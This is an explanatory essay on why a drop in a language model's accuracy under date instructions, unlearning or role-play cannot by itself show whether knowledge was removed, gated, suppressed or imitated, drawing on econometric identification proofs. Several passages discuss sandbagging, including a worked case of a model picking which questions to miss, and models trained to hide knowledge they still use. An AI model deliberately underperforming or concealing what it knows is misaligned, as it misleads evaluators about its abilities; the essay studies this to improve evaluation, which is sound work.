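# Observational equivalence in language-model evaluations: restriction, suppressed knowledge and role-play as explanations of the same drop in accuracy

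## How language models are tested on what they know, and why testers withhold information

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text to follow it. Developers and researchers test these models mostly by asking questions and marking the answers. In some tests, the model has to do without something it has learned. An economist who wants to know how well a model forecasts recessions may tell it to ignore everything after 2007. A developer may train a model further so that it loses its knowledge of a dangerous subject, and a teacher may want it to answer like a pupil who has not had the lesson yet. A lower score does not establish that the model has stopped using the information, because the score would fall just the same if the model still had the answer and held it back, or if it were imitating someone less informed.

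Econometricians call two explanations observationally equivalent when they predict the same data. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) applied the term to language models in a study of economic forecasts. Testers in other fields also cannot tell such explanations apart when they have only the model's answers to go by and the test involves withheld information, meaning facts or answers that the model is not supposed to use.

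### Inside a language model

A model's parameters are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. During training, an automatic procedure goes through an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and gradually adjusts the parameters until the model predicts that text well. Whatever the model retains of the text is spread across the parameters rather than stored as separate entries, so a tester cannot simply look up a fact, such as last May's unemployment rate, and delete it.

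The training cutoff is the date after which nothing entered the training data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues studied a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a cutoff of October 2023. They asked the model for the monthly change in US payroll employment, giving it only the name of the series and the date. Its average error was 0.00 percent for dates in the ten years before the cutoff and 97.4 percent for dates after it.

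Once training ends, a model's parameters stay fixed while people use it. The prompt, which is the text the model receives, changes from one request to the next. In many products, the developer puts a system message before the user's words, with standing instructions about the model's role or limits. Both can change an answer a great deal without altering the parameters. Fine-tuning does alter them, through further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually to change how the model behaves.

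As a model processes a prompt, it computes many intermediate numbers, called internal activations, which differ from prompt to prompt. Researchers who have the model's files can record or change these numbers, whereas someone who uses the model through a company's website normally sees only text. The model's immediate output is a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws at random from these probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers, and a tester who asks it many times observes a distribution of answers.

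### Scoring the answers

Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. It means little without the chance level, the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 25 percent on questions with four options. The chance level is harder to set when some outcomes are more common than others. If the economy grew by more than 2 percent in four quarters out of five, a program that always answered "more than 2 percent" would be 80 percent accurate without any knowledge of the economy. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked whether growth had exceeded 2.5 percent because it did so in about half of the historical quarters, which puts chance near 50 percent.

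Forecasters usually give probabilities, and for these the common measure is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

B = (p − y)²

Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to two events that happen, and 0.2 and 0.6 to two that do not. The four penalties are 0.01, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.36, and their average is about 0.14. If any probability above 0.5 counts as a "yes", accuracy is three out of four. A forecaster who answered 0.5 every time would score 0.25, which *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses as the baseline for an uninformed forecast. Confident mistakes bring much larger penalties, such as about 0.90 for a forecast of 0.95 on an event that never happens. A model that remembered the outcomes would score close to zero.

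Since smaller Brier scores are better, "a low score" can mislead. Here it always means poor performance, whatever the scale.

### Four reasons for withholding information

According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), the ideal way to test a forecaster is to ask about the future and mark the answers as events unfold. That can take years, so most researchers run a backtest instead. They pick a past date and ask the model to forecast, as of that date, events whose outcomes are already on record. They could use only events after the model's training cutoff, but there are few of these, especially for the newest models, which people most want to test. The nine models that Li and colleagues tested had cutoffs between April 2024 and January 2025, so a fair comparison on questions new to every model has to use events after January 2025.

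A researcher can easily backtest an ordinary statistical model by leaving the later data out of the file. Testers can similarly restrict the documents that a language model reads during a test. *WorldReasoner* (2026) describes a benchmark that filters evidence so that the model receives only what was available at a simulated date. This filtering still requires care. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the case of a search engine that, despite a date restriction, returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College, a topic that was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021.

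Filtering the documents a model is given does not remove what it learned in training. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a 2007 newspaper article on housing. A model trained only on text up to that year might label the article's tone optimistic, while a model also trained on later text, including text about the 2008 crash, might label it negative. A model can also learn the answer to a test question without seeing the question in training. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) points out that the later events that settle a question also shape a great deal of other text, and a model can pick up the outcome from that text.

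Testers therefore try a date instruction, a prompt that tells the model to use only what was known before a given date. They hope that a fall in the score means the model has stopped using hindsight. They also want to use the lower score as a measure of skill, which requires it to match the score the model would have got at the time.

A language model's training data can include dangerous information, such as how to grow pathogens or break into computer systems. Retraining a large model from scratch without this text is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove the knowledge afterwards. They call this unlearning, which means further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge. A typical test asks multiple-choice questions on both the dangerous subject and harmless ones. Researchers hope to see accuracy fall to chance on the dangerous subject and stay the same on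 the harmless ones.

A low score has to show more for this tester than for the forecaster. A backtest is sound as long as hindsight doesn't affect the answers it collects. A developer who publishes a model's parameters needs the knowledge to be inaccessible to everyone, including users who write clever prompts and people who fine-tune the model themselves.

**People and characters who know less.** Social scientists use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, and others use them as practice pupils for trainee teachers or as characters in games. These roles can require a model to act as if it knows less than it does. A model playing a medieval physician, for example, should not prescribe antibiotics. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), a study of the failure to forecast the inflation of 2021, finds that a model's forecasts differ systematically between a senior and a junior persona. The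 paper attributes the difference to the patterns of text that each persona calls up, not to a change in anything like economic belief. It also argues that a model cannot fully simulate a forecast made before an event if it has read about that event in hindsight.

In role-play tests, a low score should show that the model resembles the person it is simulating. The tester wants the model to miss the questions that the real person would miss, and preferably to give the same wrong answers. A score of zero would be a bad result for a simulated pupil who should get half the test right. The information can remain in the model's parameters as long as it doesn't affect how the model plays the role.

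Before a company releases a model, its own staff or a government institute may test it for dangerous abilities, such as whether it can help a novice build a weapon or find and exploit flaws in software. The developer may have kept the relevant text out of the training data, trained the model not to help, or taken no particular precautions. In every case, the evaluator wants a low score to mean that the model lacks the ability.

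A low score shows that a model lacks an ability only if the test draws out the model's best performance. Evaluators call methods for doing this elicitation. They try different prompts, supply tools, and sometimes fine-tune the model on similar tasks. They particularly worry about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. Misreading a safety test is also more serious than misreading a backtest, because it may put a dangerous system into general use rather than produce a wrong paper or a bad investment.

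### What data can settle

Each of these testers observes a model's answers and infers the reason for them, which can't be observed directly. Econometricians faced the same kind of inference when studying markets. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) traces the textbook example to Philip Wright, who noticed in 1915 that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which oddly sloped upwards, was really a supply curve.

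A demand curve gives the quantity that buyers would take at each price, and a supply curve gives the quantity that sellers would offer. Neither is visible. The records show one price and one quantity for each period, the point where the two curves happened to cross. Write q for quantity, p for price, and u and v for the unseen shifts, averaging zero, that move the curves from one period to the next. Suppose the truth is:

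Demand: q = 12 − 2p + u

Supply: q = 3 + p + v

With no shifts, the price is 3 and the quantity 6. In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, Koopmans (1949) imagined a prankster who knows the true equations and blends them. Two thirds of the demand equation plus one third of the supply equation gives q = 9 − p + (2u + v)/3, which the prankster presents as the demand curve. One sixth of demand plus five sixths of supply gives q = 4.5 + 0.5p + (u + 5v)/6, which he presents as the supply curve. The false demand curve slopes down and the false supply curve slopes up, as expected of real ones, and every price and quantity that satisfies the true pair also satisfies the false pair. Unless the economist can make a further assumption, such as that u and v are independent of each other, he cannot tell the false pair from the true one, however much market data he has.

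The difference between the two pairs of curves matters as soon as someone acts on it. Both pairs fit all the data from the untaxed market, but they predict different effects from a tax of 3 per unit on sellers. The true curves imply that the quantity sold falls from 6 to 4, and the false ones imply that it falls to 5.

Koopmans defines two structures as observationally equivalent if they generate the same probability distribution of the observed variables under all outside conditions that the data could cover. In our example, a structure is a pair of curves together with the behaviour of their shifts. A quantity is identified if it has the same value in every structure equivalent to the true one. Lewbel's test is whether we would know the quantity if we knew everything about the population behind our data. If the data contain only prices and quantities, we would still not know the slope of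 the demand curve.

A different kind of data can make one of the curves identifiable. In Koopmans's next example, the product is a crop, and rainfall shifts supply but not demand. As rainfall varies, the supply curve moves along a fixed demand curve, which identifies the demand curve but not the supply curve. This result also depends on the assumptions that rainfall affects supply and does not change what buyers want. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, summarizes the logic as assumptions plus data giving conclusions, and notes that philosophers of science discuss much the same problem as the underdetermination of theories by evidence.

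Asking more questions of the same kind reduces the noise in an estimate, but it doesn't help with a quantity that is unidentified. If a model is right 60 percent of the time, a test of 100 questions will measure that with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and a test of 10,000 questions with one of about half a point. Manski's basic example of an unidentified quantity comes from missing data, such as the answers a language model would have given to questions it refused. If a model refuses 20 of every 100 questions and gets 60 of the other 80 right, it would have got between 60 and 80 percent right if it had answered them all. Another million questions, a fifth of them refused, would leave that range exactly as wide.

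Manski (2022) observes in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that problems of this sort can be solved only with stronger assumptions or a different kind of data. One could assume that the refused questions are no harder or easier for the model than the rest, which gives an estimate of 75, but there is little reason to believe this of a model trained to refuse dangerous questions in particular. Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility, meaning that an inference becomes less credible as its assumptions become stronger.

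A quantity is partially identified when the data and the stated assumptions rule out some of its possible values but leave more than one. The remaining values form the identified set, which runs from 60 to 80 in the example of the refusals.

The identified set can be too wide to be of much use. Zhang and Stadie ask how much remembering outcomes improves a model's Brier score in a backtest. They assume that remembering does not worsen the score on average and has no effect on questions resolved after the cutoff. On those assumptions alone, the improvement can be anything from zero to one minus the model's average score on questions resolved before the cutoff. If that average is 0.15, memory may have improved the score by anything from 0 to 0.85, and a larger backtest does not narrow the range. For date instructions, Lopez-Lira and colleagues find that the identified set for the forecast the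 tester wants contains every possible answer.

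## Three explanations of one drop in accuracy

Suppose a tester has 100 yes/no questions about events from 2016 to 2019, such as whether Britain would vote to leave the European Union in its 2016 referendum. A model whose training data run to 2023 gets 98 right. That score is realistic. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for past values of rates such as inflation and unemployment, its answers fell on the correct side of a chosen threshold more than 96 percent of the time. The tester then adds an instruction to use only what was known at the end of 2015, and the model gets 60 right.

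The model now answers "no" to the question about the referendum. This may be an honest forecast that turned out wrong, since most observers in 2015 expected Britain to stay, but the model could also have arrived at "no" in two other ways.

### What the answer depends on

Under restriction, the withheld information does not affect the answer. The model estimates from the polls and commentary up to 2015 that "no" is more likely. It would have answered "no" under the same instruction even if its training data had never mentioned the result.

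Under suppression, the model has the answer "yes" available but is steered away from it, so it outputs "no". The instruction may do the steering, or fine-tuning may have given the model a general tendency to avoid such answers. Suppression requires only that the known answer determine which answer the model avoids, so the model doesn't need a plan to deceive anyone.

Under role-play, the model predicts how a less informed respondent would answer and gives that answer. Its training data includes a great deal of what people wrote in 2015, from which it predicts that a commentator of that year would expect a vote to stay, so it answers "no". Lopez-Lira and colleagues note that a model may draw on memorized past forecasts and beliefs to simulate an answer that suits the period.

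A hypothetical change to the training data shows how the explanations differ. Suppose Britain had voted to stay and every later text said so, while everything written before 2016 was the same. Under restriction, the model would still answer "no", because nothing it relies on has changed. Under suppression, it would answer "yes", because "no" would now be the answer to avoid. Under role-play, it would still answer "no", unless the different result had also altered its picture of 2015. This could happen because much of the training text about 2015 was written by people who knew the result.

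| Explanation | What the answer depends on | Answer if Britain had voted to stay | Answer if the model pictured a respondent who expected Leave to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Evidence up to 2015 | No | No |
| Suppression | The known result, which the model avoids | Yes | No |
| Role-play | The reply expected from someone in 2015 | No, unless hindsight colours the picture | Yes |

These are definitions, and a tester with one model and one history can't run them as experiments.

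The three explanations also concern what produces an answer, whatever the motive. A sandbagging model could use either suppression or role-play. For example, it might pick 60 as a believable score for a forecaster in 2015 and then choose 38 questions to miss. The target score is based on a less informed respondent, but the model has to use the correct answers it has to be sure of missing those 38 questions, so each of the 38 wrong answers is a case of suppression.

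### Removal and gating

Restriction can mean removal, where the information is gone from the parameters, or gating, where it is still there but has no effect on a given answer. A prompt doesn't change the parameters, so a date instruction can achieve gating at best. Further training might achieve either.

Gating is enough for a forecast test, even if the same model would tell another user the referendum result a minute later. A teacher who wants a simulated pupil does not need restriction at all, because the teacher asked for role-play.

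A developer who publishes a model's parameters and claims that hazardous knowledge is gone needs that knowledge to have been removed, because a gate that only blocks access to it may fail under another prompt or after further training. Much the same is true of an evaluator who wants to report that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, distinguish three depths of unlearning. Behavioural suppression stops the model from producing the material under standard prompts. Representation-level attenuation weakens the traces inside the model, but an attacker may still recover part of the material. True forgetting makes the model equivalent, in outputs and internal representations, to one trained without the material. In their account, the depth needed depends on the threat. Behavioural suppression is enough to stop a model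 from reproducing copyrighted text under ordinary use. Protecting private personal data requires attenuation, and removing hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting, which none of the methods they review reliably achieves.

Their "behavioural suppression" is broader than suppression as defined here. It also covers gated knowledge, because an attacker may be able to recover an answer from the parameters whether the model avoids it or doesn't use it. That grouping makes sense for security, but a forecaster has to separate the two cases, because a forecast is usable if the model didn't use the answer but not if it avoided it.

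### How each explanation produces a score of 60

Under restriction, the model forecasts each of the 100 events from evidence up to 2015, and their outcomes don't affect its answers. It gets 60 right because the evidence favors the correct answer in those cases.

Under the suppression explanation, the model has the right answer to 98 of the 100 questions but gives a wrong answer to 38 of them. It also gets the other two wrong, which leaves 60 correct answers.

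Under the role-play explanation, the model gives the answer it predicts a commentator in 2015 would give, and 60 of those answers are correct. All three explanations could produce the same answer to every question.

The 60 percent figure measures the model's forecasting skill if restriction explains the drop in accuracy. If the model is suppressing knowledge, the figure doesn't measure forecasting at all, and if it is role-playing, the figure reflects the model's estimate of how good commentators were in 2015.

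An instruction may also work on some questions and fail on others. Let w be the share of questions on which restriction took hold, and q the model's accuracy on those questions. On the rest, suppose the model simply recalls the outcome and is right 98 percent of the time. Then:

wq + (1 − w) × 0.98 = 0.60

which gives w = 0.38 / (0.98 − q). The equation has two unknowns and the tester has one number, so many pairs fit:

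- With w = 1 and q = 0.6, the instruction worked on every question and the model has modest forecasting skill.
- With w = 0.79 and q = 0.5, the model remembered the outcomes of about a fifth of the questions and did no better than a coin toss on the others.
- With w = 0.49 and q = 0.2, the instruction failed on about half of the questions, and on the other half the model's forecasts were usually wrong.

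Sensible forecasts from the evidence of 2015 could score as low as 0.2 on yes/no questions, well below chance. People who write test questions tend to pick memorable events, and many events are memorable because they were surprising, so such forecasts would do badly on these questions.

Without further assumptions, w can be anything from 0.39 to 1 and q anything from 0 to 0.6, and each value of one fixes the other. More questions of the same kind would hardly narrow these ranges. If the tester assumes that the model's forecasts are at least as good as a coin toss, w must be at least 0.79 and q must lie between 0.5 and 0.6. These ranges are much narrower, but they are only as credible as the claim that these particular questions did not mislead people in 2015.

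The equation also depends on the model answering straightforwardly from recall wherever restriction fails. Suppose instead that restriction never works, and that the model avoids the answer it knows on a share w of the questions. It gets those questions right only when the avoided answer is wrong, which happens 2 percent of the time. Setting q = 0.02 in the equation gives w = 0.40, so the same formula yields a score of 60 percent without any restriction.

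### Other causes of a lower score

A tester should check for more ordinary causes before choosing among these explanations. Refusal is the easiest to spot. If the model declines 39 of 100 questions and gets 60 of the other 61 right, a marking program that counts refusals as mistakes will report 60 percent accuracy. Reporting refusals separately fixes this.

A long instruction or a round of fine-tuning can also make a model worse at everything. The tester can check for this by asking 100 similar control questions about events before 2016, which the instruction does not restrict. If the score on these also falls to 60, the drop is not specific to the withheld information.

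A model may also keep an ability but use it less reliably. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with an invented model that attempts each of ten tasks four times. If it always solves six tasks and never solves the other four, its pass rate is 60 percent. The rate would be the same if it solved nine tasks on some attempts but none of them on all four, with 24 successes in 40 attempts. In the second case the model can still do nearly every task, but someone who asks each question only once can't tell the two cases apart.

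Misread instructions are harder to catch. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns that a single failed item may come from unstable generation, ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that extracts the answer. Date instructions are prone to ambiguity. A model told that it is 2015 may take "Did Britain vote to leave?" as a question about the present and answer "no", because no vote has taken place yet. If it answered "no" to all 100 questions in a test for this reason, and "no" was correct for 60 of them, it would score 60 percent. Asking "Will Britain vote to leave?" avoids the problem.

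Finally, a poor prompt may fail to bring out what the model can do, which evaluators call weak elicitation. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can draw out, from absent ones, which a model can acquire only through training. In the running example, the earlier score of 98 shows that the model could already produce the answers. An evaluator who tests a new model for dangerous skills often has no such earlier score, so a weak result could mean that the skill is either latent or absent.

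Weak elicitation can amount to accidental gating. If a clumsy prompt leaves the referendum result with no influence on the answer, the forecaster has what the test requires. But the same prompt would falsely reassure a safety evaluator, since somebody else may write a better one.

### Competence, performance and trying

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Harding and Sharadin (2024) illustrate the distinction in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* with a man called Kevin who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may get them wrong in a badly lit room, but he still has the ability. Likewise, the fall in accuracy from 98 to 60 is a drop in performance and does not by itself show a loss of competence.

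Performance can also overstate a model's ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The reply, 57, is correct but is no evidence that the model can add.

Their account of capability handles both cases with a condition. A model has the capability to do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at X. These conditions include the prompt, the sampling settings and any software around the model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea by listing access method, settings, tools and the permitted amount of computation among the elements of an evaluation.

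Harding and Sharadin call an output directed at X a case of "trying", though they say the choice of word doesn't matter. They propose a behavioural test: changing the input in a way that matters for X should change the output, and other changes should not. If a model is trying to add, replacing 23 with 24 should alter its answer, but rewording "23 + 34" as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. The model told to output 57 fails this test because it still outputs 57 when 23 becomes 24. An evaluator should discard outputs that fail and judge the capability on the rest.

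The result for the 100 questions depends on which outputs the evaluator discards. An evaluator may want to measure whether the model can report what happened. If suppression produced the score, the evaluator should discard the 38 avoided answers, which leaves 60 right out of 62, or 97 percent, and the capability is clearly intact. If restriction produced the score, the model was forecasting throughout, so all 100 answers count towards its forecasting ability and none of them shows whether it could have reported the outcomes. The evaluator would already have to know what the model was trying to do to choose between these readings.

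Suppose a model is told to answer every question wrongly. If it has the answers, it will deny that Britain voted to leave and, if asked, affirm that Britain voted to stay. It must have the answers to get yes/no questions wrong so consistently. Yet on a literal reading of the behavioural test, the model would wrongly count as trying to answer correctly and failing every time, because its output changes when the facts in the question change but not when only the wording does.

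Harding and Sharadin count a change as irrelevant when it leaves the underlying question the same. Deleting the instruction to fail is such a change, yet it flips the answers. The model was therefore not trying to answer correctly, and "give the opposite of the truth" explains its output better.

This works when the evaluator can delete the cause of the failure from the prompt. If training produced the tendency to fail, there may be nothing in the prompt to delete. The model would then pass the behavioural test, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it had tried sincerely but lacked the ability. Harding and Sharadin concede that behavioural evidence never fully determines which explanation is best, and suggest that evaluators may also need to look at a model's internal workings.

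**A model that never tries.** Developers often fine-tune a model on human ratings of its answers, partly to stop it producing harmful material. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly changes how often the model attempts a harmful task and has little effect on how often it succeeds when it does. Clever prompts get around the training, and a little more fine-tuning undoes it. They argue similarly that a model combined with an external filter that blocks harmful outputs lacks the ability, although the model alone still has it.

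The account has a problem if the training works perfectly, so that no prompt can get the model to try. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. Philosophers have long raised this objection to conditional accounts of human abilities. Harding and Sharadin mention one repair, which requires that some action practically available to the model would lead to success. They suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out.

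On the repaired account, a gate that held under every possible prompt would remove the ability even though the information was still in the parameters. That might satisfy a company that keeps its model behind a website, if it could verify that the gate always held. It isn't enough for a developer who publishes the parameters, because users can then modify the model as well as prompt it. Harding and Sharadin point out that if a small amount of fine-tuning brings out an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it.

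### An actor who uses only period evidence

Suppose the model plays an analyst in 2015, sets out the polls and economic arguments of the time, and concludes from them that the answer is "no". This is role-play, since the model is producing what it expects from a less informed respondent. It is also restriction if the model would have chosen and weighed the same evidence had it never learned the result, and in that case a forecaster has no reason to object to the role-play.

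The proviso is difficult to check. Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn that later events can influence judgments about what is "relevant" or "risky" in an old document. A model that has learned how the referendum went might give more space to discontent outside London than it otherwise would have, even if every fact in its answer dates from 2015 or earlier.

Even a model that plays its role perfectly might not give the forecaster the right number. Lopez-Lira and colleagues want to know how the never-informed model would answer, meaning the model that the same training procedure would have produced without the withheld information. They define its answer as a reply to the plain question, with no added instruction and so no role to play. If that model would have forecast better than the analyst, a score of 60 understates its skill, even though hindsight has not affected any answer.

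### A model that hides a fact and uses its consequences

A model can withhold a fact when asked about it and still use it in other answers. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to do this. One of them writes replies that fit a female user but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Such denials are not enough to call a model restricted. The three labels apply to a particular answer and a stated body of information, so the same model can get different labels on different questions.

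*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) finds a similar split when models are told to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. Three models changed their answers as instructed about 82.5 percent of the time when questions asked directly about a later fact, but about 19.2 percent of the time when the later fact affected the right answer only indirectly. One question of the indirect kind gives the model a cutoff of 2018 and asks when the Tokyo Olympics took place. The right answer is 2020, the scheduled year, because nobody in 2018 knew of the pandemic that would delay the Games to 2021.

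An answer of "2021" may come from a memorized year for the Games rather than from reasoning about the pandemic. The difference doesn't matter to a forecaster, because the date instruction excludes all information from after 2018, including the postponement. The answer therefore doesn't meet the definition of restriction, even if the model also outputs a statement that it has never heard of COVID-19.

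A changed answer is weaker evidence than an unchanged one, because these questions had two options and the study counted any switch as a success. A model that gave the opposite of every known answer would have got full marks. Models built to reason at length before replying did much better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 switched about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 14 percent for DeepSeek-V3. The paper attributes this to causal reasoning, which might mean better gating but would also help a model role-play by working out what someone in 2018 would say.

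Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, score indirect questions of this kind with two measures. The soft measure counts answers that changed, and the hard measure counts answers that were right for the date. When they had GPT-4o restate its cutoff before replying, it changed 77 percent of its answers and chose the right one for the date 65 percent of the time. In 12 or 13 percent of cases, then, the answer changed but was still wrong for the date. Either suppression or a sincere but mistaken forecast could produce that pattern.

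## The argument that outputs cannot reveal the right explanation

Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that a researcher cannot infer from a model's answers under a date instruction how the never-informed model would have answered. The proof holds for any wording of the instruction and any number of questions. It is a few lines long, and it is strong because it assumes little about how the two models are related.

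### The proof on a question with two answers

Write θ for the parameters of the fully trained model, which has learned from text written before and after the date in the question. Write θₜ for the parameters of the never-informed model. Q is the question and P is an added instruction, such as "use only what was known at the end of 2015". A scoring function S gives every possible answer y a number that depends on the parameters, the question and the instruction, and the model outputs the answer with the highest number. Then:

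Constrained output: the y with the highest S(y; θ, Q, P)

Target: the y with the highest S(y; θₜ, Q, no instruction)

The researcher sees the constrained output but wants the target. The two lines have different parameters, so the researcher is relying on a change of prompt to make up for a change of training.

Take the question of whether Britain will vote to leave the European Union, asked as of the end of 2015, with some invented scores:

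| Model and prompt | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained, plain question | 9.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Fully trained, date instruction | 3.0 | 3.5 | No |
| Never-informed, plain question, in world A | 2.2 | 3.1 | No |
| Never-informed, plain question, in world B | 3.3 | 2.6 | Yes |

The researcher sees only the outputs in the first two rows. The proof runs as follows:

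1. For each possible answer, some setting of the parameters makes the model give that answer to the plain question. Lopez-Lira and colleagues call this assumption decision reachability.
2. The instructed model outputs "no". By reachability, some parameters would produce "no" without any instruction, and the proof describes the instruction as if it had replaced θ with those parameters. This is only a way of writing down what the researcher saw, since an instruction leaves the real parameters alone.
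3. Imagine two worlds that share θ and the effect of the instruction. The researcher sees "no" in both.
4. By reachability again, let θₜ be parameters that output "no" in world A and parameters that output "yes" in world B. Nothing the researcher has seen conflicts with either choice.

Constrained outputs cannot uniquely identify the never-informed answer (Proposition 1). Corollary 1 is the stronger result that the identified set is the whole list of answers, because Step 4 works for every answer on it. Here the set is "yes" and "no", and on a question with ten options it would be all ten. A correct forecast is no easier to interpret than a wrong one, since both worlds would still have been possible if the instructed model had output "yes".

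The result also holds when the model picks its answers at random according to their probabilities, instead of always choosing the top one. Suppose the instructed model says "no" 70 percent of the time. Softmax, the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities, gives a 70–30 split when two scores differ by about 0.85, and other splits for other gaps. The never-informed model could therefore have any split, including this one, so the researcher could not tell the two models apart even by knowing the instructed model's probabilities exactly.

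Testing more prompts doesn't help either, because the proof allows the instruction to have a different effect on each question. For a test of 100 questions, reachability must hold for complete sets of 100 answers, which is a modest requirement for a network with billions of parameters. The never-informed model could then score anything from 0 to 100, whatever the instructed model scored.

The two worlds in the proof differ only in the answer the model would have given if it had never been informed. The instructed model does the same computation in both, so the proof does not show that restriction, suppression and role-play are observationally equivalent. Lopez-Lira and colleagues make that claim separately, saying that any output fits both an instruction that worked and one that failed. This is right for a single answer, and for a score of 60 out of 100 on its own. But the proof does not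 rule out a test on which the three explanations predict different answers.

### Fine-tuning and memory tests

Corollary 2 extends the result to fine-tuning aimed at making a model forget. If a researcher sees only the fine-tuned model's answers, the never-informed answer could again be anything. The paper labels its two worlds "genuine forgetting" and "behavioral suppression", but the construction doesn't use this distinction and again varies only the never-informed answer. If fine-tuning had reproduced the never-informed model, the two models would have to give the same answer, yet the proof allows them to differ even in the world of genuine forgetting. The conclusion about the never-informed answer still holds, but it doesn't settle whether outputs can distinguish forgetting from hiding.

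Lopez-Lira and colleagues say that the solution is white-box verification, which means examining the model's parameters and internal computations. However, *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce the same parameters, so the parameters alone cannot show which data produced them. The paper concludes that a developer who claims to have removed someone's data must provide evidence about the procedure. A forecaster does not need to know that history, because a model with the same parameters as one that never had the information will give the same answers, however it was trained.

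A researcher might instead test the model's memory first and keep only the questions it seems unable to answer from recall. According to Remark 1 in the paper, this is unsafe because a different prompt may bring out something the first one missed, so any memory test gives only a lower bound on what the parameters contain.

In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) gave GPT-4o the first half of the descriptions of 10,000 bills from the US Congress and asked it to complete them. It reproduced 344 exactly. It had therefore learned something about at least 344 of the bills, and possibly all 10,000, since a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. Telling it to ignore everything after each bill's introduction only reduced the number of exact completions to 330. With 10,000 financial headlines, a similar instruction raised the number from 60 to 73.

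According to Remark 1, positive evidence of memory is also conclusive. That is reasonable for a long passage reproduced word for word, but correct short answers are weaker evidence. Given descriptions of bills, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether they would pass the House of Representatives 91.2 percent of the time. Only 7.4 percent of the bills passed, so a program that always answered "fails" would have been right 92.6 percent of the time.

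Models sometimes do well on questions about outcomes they cannot know. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, tested models trained only on text from before a fixed date. They gave each model the date of a change in US interest rates and asked whether the central bank had raised or cut them. The score was the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen rise as more likely to be a rise than a randomly chosen cut, so guessing gives 0.5. One family of models scored 0.79 on 31 changes, although each answer came from a version whose training text ended before the year of the change. The researchers don't know what pattern the models were using.

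### Questions that hindsight does not change

The problem disappears when the fully trained and never-informed models would give the same answer to the plain question. Lopez-Lira and colleagues call such a task future-invariant. The researcher can then use the fully trained model's answer as the target without a date instruction.

One suggested test is whether an analyst's answer would differ if the analyst knew what happened later. It would not differ for counting the words in a document, identifying its language or copying out the names in it, but it probably would for judging its tone or picking out what is important. Some tasks that look like copying also require judgement. For example, extracting all the risks mentioned in a company's conference call with investors requires deciding what counts as a risk.

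A model can give a wrong answer even about a plain fact if it has memorized a later version of that fact. Suppose a 2015 report gives economic growth as 2.0 percent and the statistical office later revises the figure to 2.4. A model asked to copy the figure from the report might return the revised number.

The formal definition is broader than the analyst test because it requires only that the two models give the same answer, for whatever reason. If the never-informed model would have forecast a vote to leave, the referendum question counts as future-invariant, even though the fully trained model answers "yes" from memory. A researcher cannot establish this from the fully trained model's outputs, because the definition depends on the never-informed model's answer, which is what the researcher is trying to find. The analyst test is useful because it gives the researcher a reason, based on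 the nature of the task, to expect the two answers to agree.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes reachability, which is easy to accept for a large network and a short list of answers. It also assumes that the researcher sees only outputs, so it does not apply to researchers who have the model's files.

The most important feature of the proof is that Lopez-Lira and colleagues assume nothing about how the effect of the instruction relates to the never-informed parameters. Reachability means that, for each answer, some parameters produce it. The proof then allows any of these to be the never-informed parameters, although those must come from a particular training procedure applied to particular text. Suppose someone asks on 31 December 2015 whether Britain will still be in the European Union the next day. Some parameters produce the answer "no", but it is hard to believe that training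 on the news of 2015 would lead to them. A researcher who rules them out is left with an identified set containing only "yes".

Corollary 1 therefore depends on allowing every possible scoring function. In this example, though, the researcher could have ruled out "no" without running the test. The constrained output itself is informative only if the researcher makes an assumption that connects it with the never-informed answer.

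Suppose the instructed model answers 60 of 100 two-option questions correctly, and the researcher assumes that its answers match the never-informed model's on at least 80 of the 100. At most 20 answers then differ. The never-informed model would score 40 if all 20 were among the instructed model's correct answers, and 80 if all 20 were among its wrong ones. The assumption therefore narrows the identified set for the never-informed model's score from 0–100 to 40–80.

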